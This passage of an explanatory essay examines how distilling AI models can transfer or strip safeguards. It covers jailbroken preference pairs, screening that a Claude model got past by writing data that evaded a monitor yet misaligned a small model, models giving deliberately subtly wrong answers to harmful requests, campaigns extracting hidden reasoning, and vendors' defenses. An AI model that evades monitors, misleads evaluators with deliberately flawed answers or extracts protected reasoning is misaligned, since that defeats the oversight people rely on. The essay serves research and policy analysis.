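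Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by Abhishek Shetty, one of the paper's authors, say that such data is best understood as bringing out tendencies the student already had. The student could speak Spanish before training, and the pairs worked like an instruction to do so by default.

Nobody needs to select pairs of default and jailbroken answers for a hidden lean, because every chosen answer comes from the jailbroken model and every rejected answer from the default one. If log-linearity holds, training on these pairs should push a student toward acting as though it had received the jailbreak itself. The student might then pick up other effects of the jailbreak, such as a swaggering tone or a disregard for unrelated rules, even if no single film review shows them. The published experiments don't test this theoretical prediction. It concerns the student's disposition, so it gives no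 reason to expect the student to become a better critic.

### Data that passes a screen

Companies that fine-tune models often screen the data first, with keyword filters or by having another model read each example. These methods can miss the effects described above. Dang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the filtered plans, and it caught all five destructive examples they planted as a test. It removed one of the 1,200 real plans, but students trained on the rest still took destructive actions first 41.8% of the time.

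Screening can also fail when someone tries to defeat it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Claude model, given enough attempts, wrote training data that passed a monitor like those Anthropic uses and still made a small research model misaligned. The monitor is only one of Anthropic's defenses, and the company never deployed the resulting models.

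However, no one needs to intend the harm. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) examined UltraChat, a public collection of conversations that passes OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. The study used language models to predict what a student model would learn from the data, then removed examples based on these predictions. On a multiple-choice test of 15 kinds of misbehavior, four student models behaved better when trained on the filtered data than when trained on the full data.

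*Follow the Gradient* (2026) judges each example by how it would change the model's weights, because examples that look unrelated can change a model in the same way. Some harmless-looking data seemed to weaken safety, including records of failed tool calls and plain, direct answers. A company usually wants direct answers from a teacher, so a filter strict enough to remove them could remove much of the data the company paid for.

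## Did the behavior come from the teacher, or did the student already have it?

When a student starts judging films after training on the film model's jailbroken opinions, it may have learned the behavior from that teacher, or the training may have brought out a behavior it already had. To find out which, researchers have to train copies of the student on other data and see how often those copies start judging films too. They also have to work out what a jailbroken opinion shows about the teacher.

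### What a jailbroken answer is evidence of

Suppose the jailbroken film model writes that *Vertigo* drags in its second half. The remark could express a *disposition*, a stable tendency to judge the film this way, which the vendor's training had suppressed. It could draw on *knowledge* of the film's pacing. Or it could be a *performance*, in which the model wrote what a critic might say because the prompt called for one. A disposition should produce roughly the same verdict when the prompt is reworded, whereas a performance should change with the prompt.

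Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested how much playing a character changes what a model treats as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, such as Darwin in 1882, who has never heard of DNA. They then used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to estimate whether the model treated a statement as true, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character taught it to talk like the figure without much change in what it treated as true. The score of falsehoods from the figure's era rose by only 0.05, and the model stood by such claims 14.2% of the time when challenged.

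In another of their methods, a DeepSeek model wrote answers in character, and DPO on preference pairs trained Llama to prefer them to its own out-of-character answers. Llama then trained on in-character descriptions of itself. Together, these steps raised the falsehoods' score by 0.124, and the model maintained the falsehoods 62.3% of the time. The DeepSeek model was only role-playing, yet the student acquired something closer to a disposition. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the pairs from that of the self-descriptions. The researchers also acknowledge that a probe may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

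Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that training on an answer makes a model more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Their evidence includes models that learned to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests and then began to misbehave in general. The same answers did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then just following instructions. By the same reasoning, a student trained on a harsh review that follows a plain question about *Vertigo* may learn to be opinionated, even if the teacher wrote the review only because its prompt demanded one.

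Jailbroken answers can also understate what the teacher knows. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that they can be less accurate than the model's normal answers, and that the size of the loss varies widely. The loss seems to shrink as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average drop of 33.1% in benchmark performance for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. A bad answer is therefore only weak evidence that the teacher lacks the knowledge, though a good answer is decent evidence that it has it.

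*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong. A harmful-sounding answer therefore may not show that the model complied with the request. A student trained on these subtly wrong answers could learn the errors along with the tone.

### The comparisons a sound experiment needs

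Each comparison below tests a different explanation for why the student started judging films. All of them should use the same prompts, number of pairs and training settings, and answers of similar length.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The student before training | It already judged films this often |
| A copy trained on pairs of its own answers | Any contrast between refusing and judging would release the behavior |
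| A copy trained on refusals and reviews by people | Any competent reviews would do, whoever wrote them |
| A copy trained on another model's pairs | Any capable teacher would do |
| A copy trained on the teacher's pairs with shuffled labels | Seeing the text was enough, whichever answer the trainer preferred |

The second row best separates inheritance from release, because a student's own answers can't contain anything it got from the teacher. It also requires a way to get the student to judge films before training. If none can be found, the student may lack the behavior, but failing to elicit it doesn't prove that.

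In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied the origin of 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination. Models that shared pre-training had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases came mainly from pre-training. However, neither dataset was built to teach a bias, so a set of pairs that all favor one behavior might have more influence.

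Besides comparing GPT-4o's answers with the student's own, Wang and colleagues tried answers that people had chosen, answers from larger open models, and the best and worst answers from a pool of 11 models. The source again made little difference on general tests. Across all of these sources, Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 56% and 58%, and Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 63%. On safety, pooled answers worked better than pairs that automatically favored another source's answer, but not as well as the student's own answers.

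Another control shuffles the labels, so that a coin flip decides which answer in each pair counts as chosen. About half of the pairs then push the student toward judging films, and the rest push it away. These pushes cancel only on average and only at the start of training, so the student may still change somewhat. A large rise in film opinions after this training would mean that the labels did not cause it.

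### An example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers run all of these comparisons and count how often each copy gives an opinion when asked for one. Every number here is invented.

| Copy of the student | Gives an opinion |
|---|---|
| Before training | 5% |
| Teacher's pairs, shuffled labels | 8% |
| Reviews and refusals by people | 49% |
| The student's own pairs | 52% |
| Another vendor's pairs | 58% |
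| The film model's pairs | 60% |

The film model's pairs raised the rate from 5% to 60%, but the student's own pairs raised it by 47 points, so at most 8 of the 55 points are specific to the teacher. The other vendor's pairs account for 6 of those 8, leaving 2 that only the film model's answers produced. Shuffled labels had little effect, so most of the change came from consistently preferring opinions to refusals.

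Even the 8-point difference may not reflect a trait of the teacher. The film model might write clearer opinions than the student, which would make the contrast easier to learn. Chance could also explain the difference. If the researchers tested each copy on 200 separate prompts, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 18 points. With 1,000 prompts, it would run from about 4 to 12. Using the same prompts for both copies would usually narrow the interval further, but adding prompts can't correct for random variation between training runs. The students that learned from a file-deleting teacher varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between runs of the same experiment, so each row of the table would need several runs.

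The comparison shows how much of the change required the film model, but not whether the film model's pairs could have taught the behavior to a student that didn't already have it. To test that, researchers would need a student trained without any film reviews, much as Lee and colleagues used a model with no Korean in their distillation experiment.

### Why a low starting rate proves little

Experiments on reinforcement learning show why a student that judges films only 5% of the time before training may still have much of this behavior for training to release.

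*Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics test after training with randomly assigned rewards and 29.1 points after training with rewards for correct answers. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics. An experimenter who tested only the rewards for correct answers could have credited them with the whole 29.1-point gain.

The result doesn't hold for every model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer test. Qwen may have seen the older test before. It completed 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain came from memorized problems.

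Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorization is a less likely explanation. They used two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, after it had started training on a more selective mix of data. They trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers.

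| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set. In one run it went from 13.5% to 80.0% after training on answers by the earlier version, which never finished above 9.5%. Since both students had the same answers and rewards, the difference between the two columns must come from the students.

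They also found two versions of the model that each solved 3.5% of the problems. After training with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Students with the same score before training can therefore differ greatly in what a little training would bring out.

Fine-tuning can also develop a behavior from a weak bias the model already had, so the behavior is neither entirely taught nor simply released. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In one comparison, this happened in 5.3% of cases before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% afterwards. The base models already had a faint internal representation of the bias, but fine-tuning made it three to five times stronger and caused it to steer their answers.

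### Tracing an answer sentence by sentence

Researchers with access to the teacher's token probabilities can look for its influence inside a single answer. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, had distilled models solve new problems. For each sentence in a solution, they calculated how likely the teacher, the original student and the distilled model were to write it at that point. Their measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities *p_k* of the sentence's *n* tokens:

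$$p=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

Suppose a distilled critic writes that *Vertigo* "sags after the first death". If this measure is 0.6 for the film model and 0.1 for the original student, the sentence counts as the teacher's. If it is 0.3 for both but 0.7 for the distilled critic, the sentence counts as *boosted*, meaning both models might have written it and training made it more likely. Two more categories cover sentences that were more likely to come from the original student and sentences that were about equally likely to come from any of the three models.

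In the open reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested, teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average, so inheritance and release seem to occur within the same solution. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where a model analyzes the question and plans its approach. In the smaller models, boosted sentences were more common in wrong solutions than in right ones, so they were not always an improvement.

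This method mostly can't be used with proprietary teachers, and it can't rule out another source. A sentence that is likely under the film model might be just as likely under any other vendor's model, so the comparison with a second teacher would still be needed.

### Willingness and skill need separate tests

The invented table counts opinions without measuring their quality. To test whether the student became a better critic, the researchers would need questions with known answers, such as which of two scenes contains a continuity error. They could then run the same comparisons using scores on these questions and calculate the gap recovered.

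In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student that already did not refuse. Training on a proprietary model's forbidden answers recovered about 51% of a capability gap, and training on its permitted answers recovered about 34%. Because the student had no refusals left to lose, these figures measure skill, not willingness, and don't show that a proprietary model's answers can make a student stop refusing. They do suggest that a student can gain skill from those answers, not only willingness.

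### Problems of measurement

The simplest way to measure refusals is to search answers for phrases like "I can't". Such a search would count "I can't rank films, but most people would put *Vertigo* first" as a refusal, although it gives a verdict, and would count evasions like "That depends on your taste" as compliance. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) rejects rule-based scoring because such scoring handles soft refusals, partial help and compliance after a warning badly. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, still reports how often refusal phrases appear, but separately from its unsafe response rate.

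Most recent studies use a language model as the judge instead. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic safety judges with human labels on a set of answers, half of which were harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. One judge's accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plainly worded requests and as high as 58% on Gemma 27B's. The judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so using several is not a reliable solution. However, the sample was hard because it contained only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Judges should do better on ordinary test sets, which include many obvious refusals.

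Judging errors that depend on style are especially damaging here because each copy of the student learns a different style. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that apologetic wording alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues report that the share of harmful answers a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points when only the style of the answers changed.

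An error of this kind could produce the entire 8-point difference in the invented example. Suppose the copy trained on the film model's pairs and the copy trained on its own pairs both give opinions 63% of the time, but the first sounds confident and the second hedges. A judge that recognizes 95% of the confident opinions and 83% of the hedged ones would report rates of 60% and 52%. To catch this error, people would have to label a sample of answers from every copy without knowing which copy wrote them.

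Small prompt sets add to the uncertainty. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the sources of noise that can make safety results impossible to compare. Jahan and Sun's handwritten test of a medical student model had only 50 prompts, and Wang and colleagues scored safety on 100. If a student gives harmful answers to 16% of 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 24%. That is precise enough to distinguish 16% from the 56% measured for the same model after training on GPT-4o's answers, but not to detect a difference of 8 points.

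Tests of skill can also mislead, because a grader can reward an answer for sounding expert. Kaunismaa and colleagues planted errors in good answers and checked whether the scores fell. A score based on technical keywords fell for only 10.5% of the errors. A grader model that compared each answer with reference answers caught about half, so even the better method would miss many mistakes that make an answer useless.

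## What do the distillation campaigns of 2026 show about lost safeguards?

American AI companies reported in 2026 that Chinese rivals had trained models on millions of answers from the American companies' models. They also warned that models trained this way would lack the originals' safeguards. The companies have described in detail who collected the answers and how, but their warning about safeguards rests mostly on inference.

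### What the vendors reported

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company says three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies on politically sensitive subjects |
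| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers that spread requests across large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the records behind these findings, so outsiders can't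 check them.

OpenAI has made similar complaints. It told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. On September 30 OpenAI described another campaign, aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1, then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the operation. According to OpenAI, the operators got the models to reproduce protected reasoning as visible text but never broke into stored conversations. The company blamed a "core cluster" of the activity on people working for Moonshot. It offered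 no technical evidence for this and told Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named three more companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory: Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies call distillation the core of all six companies' AI development. Some of the details look unreliable. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

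CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment but printed no reply. DeepSeek responded to earlier allegations that it had used American models' outputs. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) cites DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* article on R1 as a rebuttal, but that article appeared before the 2026 accusations.

The amount of data also matters. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. R1's entire fine-tuning set had an estimated 6.4 billion, and CNAS argues that the copied data would far exceed this even if split evenly among the three developers. But DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges, which would be about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length. On these figures, MiniMax and Moonshot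 collected enough to change a model substantially, but it is less clear that DeepSeek did.

### Mostly ordinary answers

Anthropic's February list of what the developers wanted contains no dangerous requests. Their prompts asked for working code, data analysis and careful reasoning, which Claude normally provides, so most of the training data would therefore be harmless answers. Neither Anthropic's February post nor Johnson's article describes anyone collecting jailbroken answers to forbidden requests, let alone pairing them with refusals. OpenAI withheld the hidden reasoning that was taken from its models, but that reasoning was a record of how the models worked, not a behavior they had learned to avoid.

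Cyber capabilities are closer to a suppressed behavior, because vendors restrict some of them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. The restrictions can also hinder distillation. Javaheri and colleagues mention a reported case in which a rival tried to improve its model's cyber skills with Claude Fable 5 but failed because safeguards kept Fable from answering cybersecurity questions.

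This fits the experiment in which students failed to learn Korean from a teacher whose Korean had been suppressed, since a skill is hard to copy from answers that never show it. But the protection is probably incomplete, because Kaunismaa and colleagues recovered about a third of a capability gap by training a student on a proprietary model's permitted answers.

DeepSeek allegedly also used Claude for the opposite purpose, to suppress a behavior. According to Anthropic, it had Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to avoid these subjects. If so, a developer that copies another model's answers can still choose what its own model will decline to discuss.

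### Does copying remove safeguards?

Anthropic wrote in February that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that prevent models from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum also says that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little, if any, of their source's safety training. Neither organization supports its claim with test results.

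The experiments on harmless data support part of the claim. A student trained on code written by Claude would not learn which requests Claude refuses, and it might stop refusing some requests it used to refuse.

However, the word "retain" is misleading, because the student never had Claude's safeguards. Some of them, such as filters and account checks, run only on Anthropic's servers. The student starts with whatever safety training its own developer has given it, and the developer can add more after distillation.

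Suppose a rival trains its model on the film model's plot summaries and then releases a model that freely judges films. The released model would look the same whether the summaries weakened a rule it used to follow, the rival never taught it such a rule, or the rival removed the rule on purpose.

Anthropic put the point differently in October, writing that distilled models have "been released without proportionally robust safeguards". This version is easier to defend because it describes only the products that developers chose to release, not how copying affected them.

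Safety tests of the accused companies' models can show how the models behave but not why. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 helped with cyberattacks more often than Llama 3.3 70B, an American open model, but complied with jailbreak prompts less often. The comparison can't show how R1 would have behaved without any American data it may have used.

The political censorship in DeepSeek V4 Flash gives more evidence of the developer's role. Yu and colleagues found that the model censors sensitive Chinese subjects much more than matching subjects elsewhere, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B does not. If DeepSeek trained its model on ordinary answers from American models, the censorship probably came from DeepSeek's own data or training rather than from those answers. A company that can teach a model to avoid questions about party leaders could presumably also teach it to decline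 questions about explosives, so a shortage of other refusals may partly reflect the company's priorities.

Nobody outside these companies can easily separate the influences. According to CNAS, measuring the effect on capability would require training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied answers and once without. The developers hold the starting model and their own training data, the copied answers are scattered among American providers, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Measuring the effect on refusals would require the same experiment, plus a safety test before the developer began its own safety training.

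### When the student beats its supposed teacher

Toner (2026), a policy researcher who testified in writing to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, sees strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models. She adds that distillation is far from the only factor in their progress, and some test results support her.

A White House memorandum of April 23 stated that models made by unauthorized distillation do not match the originals' full performance. The next day, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true. He tested models in ten scenarios where they had to find and exploit software flaws his team had discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Z.AI's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both outperformed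 Claude Opus 4.6, the model they had allegedly copied. The models are unlikely to have memorized the answers, because the flaws were not public.

Imitation alone would not normally make a student model better than its teacher, so the developers probably added something of their own, such as reinforcement learning or better data. The newer American models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM 5.1, and ten scenarios cover only a small part of what a model can do.

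A hacking test measures whether a model will attack a system as well as whether it can, because a model that declines gets no credit for knowing how. If Opus 4.6 declined some steps that GLM 5.1 carried out, part of GLM's lead would come from a difference in safeguards rather than skill, and the published scores don't separate the two.

The vendors have a commercial interest in how people read this evidence. They compete with the companies they accuse, whose open models often cost customers less. Anthropic also supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. If copying strips out safeguards, a breach of a vendor's terms becomes a national security problem. The vendors may still be right, but outsiders have good reason to ask for safety tests as detailed as the vendors' figures on accounts and exchanges.

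### Withholding the reasoning

The vendors' newest defenses focus on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese financial news report by 许, describes an Anthropic test in which a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Full reasoning also did better than summaries in OpenAI's experiment.

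Anthropic now restricts how customers can reuse Claude's stored reasoning and imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract it. It also runs classifiers that block extraction attempts and wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand. In October it reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before, so the reduction may not apply to ordinary answers.

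OpenAI reported a similar improvement in November. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) gives the average success rates of attacks in the company's automated tests:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

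If the 16,000 suspicious prompts of July 24 and 25 had succeeded at the rates in the first row, they would have yielded 8,640 pieces of reasoning under the old safeguards and 32 under the new ones. Real attackers may succeed more or less often than OpenAI's tests did, but the difference between the old and new safeguards is large enough to matter.

Javaheri and colleagues argue that vendors can still overestimate their defenses, because most tests of a student stop right after distillation, while a serious competitor would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning. They first tested a defense in which the vendor subtly spoils its model's outputs to make them worse training data. A Qwen student with half a billion parameters did worse after training on the spoiled outputs, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap with a student trained on clean ones. The damage lasted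 only when the outputs were spoiled so heavily that the teacher itself became very bad at the task.

In another experiment, they trained a small Llama student on material derived from the summaries and answers that customers can see. After reinforcement learning, it did about as well as a student trained on the full reasoning. They got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

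OpenAI's student trained on summaries also improved greatly with reinforcement learning but remained behind the student trained on full traces. The two studies differ in many ways that could explain this. Javaheri and colleagues used students with at most 3 billion parameters and tested only mathematics, while OpenAI used a far stronger teacher and tested cybersecurity.

All of these studies measured skill rather than refusals. If a vendor withholds its model's reasoning, a student trained on the outputs may be less capable, and therefore less dangerous if it has no safeguards. But withholding the reasoning can't preserve the student's refusals, because the vendor still sells the final answers, and training on harmless answers alone can be enough to weaken refusals.

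### Detecting accounts and tracing copies

Detecting coordinated accounts limits how many answers of any kind a distiller can collect. A single request for a careful data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts look suspicious. Webindia123 reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

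Each company sees only part of a campaign, though. For example, when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' prompts and answers with model developers. Cutting a campaign from millions of answers to tens of thousands would make the student model much less skilled, but may not prevent harm. Jahan and Sun's medical student model became less safe after training on only 25,000 answers.

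CNAS expects vendors to have strong incentives to stop distillers, because they would lose more by helping a competitor than they would earn from its purchases. Anthropic describes a harder choice, because distillers are paying customers and the company says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic.

A vendor can also try to trace its outputs in a finished model, such as by adding a *watermark*, a subtle statistical pattern in the text. Javaheri and colleagues point out that rephrasing the text often breaks such patterns. A model's self-description is unreliable evidence too, since OLMo-3-32B often called itself a GPT model even after fine-tuning on text written by people. Even a perfect trace would only show that copying happened, which might help a vendor win a dispute but would not make the copied model safer.

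The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend detecting suspicious activity, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The experiments with spoiled outputs suggest that small alterations may not survive further training. Large alterations would harm legitimate customers whom the vendor flagged by mistake.

### What a developer can do

The student model's developer can protect the student's refusals better than the teacher model's vendor can. This is equally true when a company distills its own model or has permission to use someone else's.

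The developer should test refusals on the same prompts before and after distillation, and again after any reinforcement learning. The prompts should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise appear safe. They should come in both chat format and plain text, since students trained on plain text lost most of their refusals only when prompted in plain text. People should check a sample of the automatic judge's decisions. If the developer also trains a copy of the student on the student's own answers to the same prompts, it can see whether the teacher's data caused a loss of refusals or any further training would have.

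Developers who use preference pairs should look for ones where the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses. As Goodfire found in Ai2's data, a small share of such pairs can cause most of the damage, even if nobody added them on purpose.

The developer can then add safety training, preferably after distillation so that distillation doesn't weaken it. In experiments by Lee, Park and colleagues, training the student on refusals it wrote itself generally worked better than training it on another model's, and usually harmed its reasoning less. Mixing a few hundred refusals into the distillation data is easier, but when Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, it prevented less than half of the increase in harmful answers. The developer also has to decide what its model should refuse, because the teacher's rules may not suit the developer's customers.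 For example, a film magazine that distills the film model probably wouldn't want to keep the ban on opinions.

### US rules in late 2026

The US government has so far responded mainly with warnings and proposals. In a memorandum of April 23 (NSTM-4), the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of deliberate campaigns to distill American models, and previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the distillers accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorized distillation. CNAS still described the bill as a proposal in June. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

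In their September advisory, the agencies make recommendations to American AI companies and say the distillers violated those companies' terms of use. A vendor can respond by closing accounts, but a company abroad that buys access through resellers can open new ones.

These measures address who copies a model and whether they have permission. The bill targets "entities of concern", so it would not obviously cover an American company that distilled a model with the vendor's consent and lost the student's refusals in the process. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions on AI models. For safeguards, the answer depends heavily on what the student's developer does after distillation, which rules on access to the teacher do not control.
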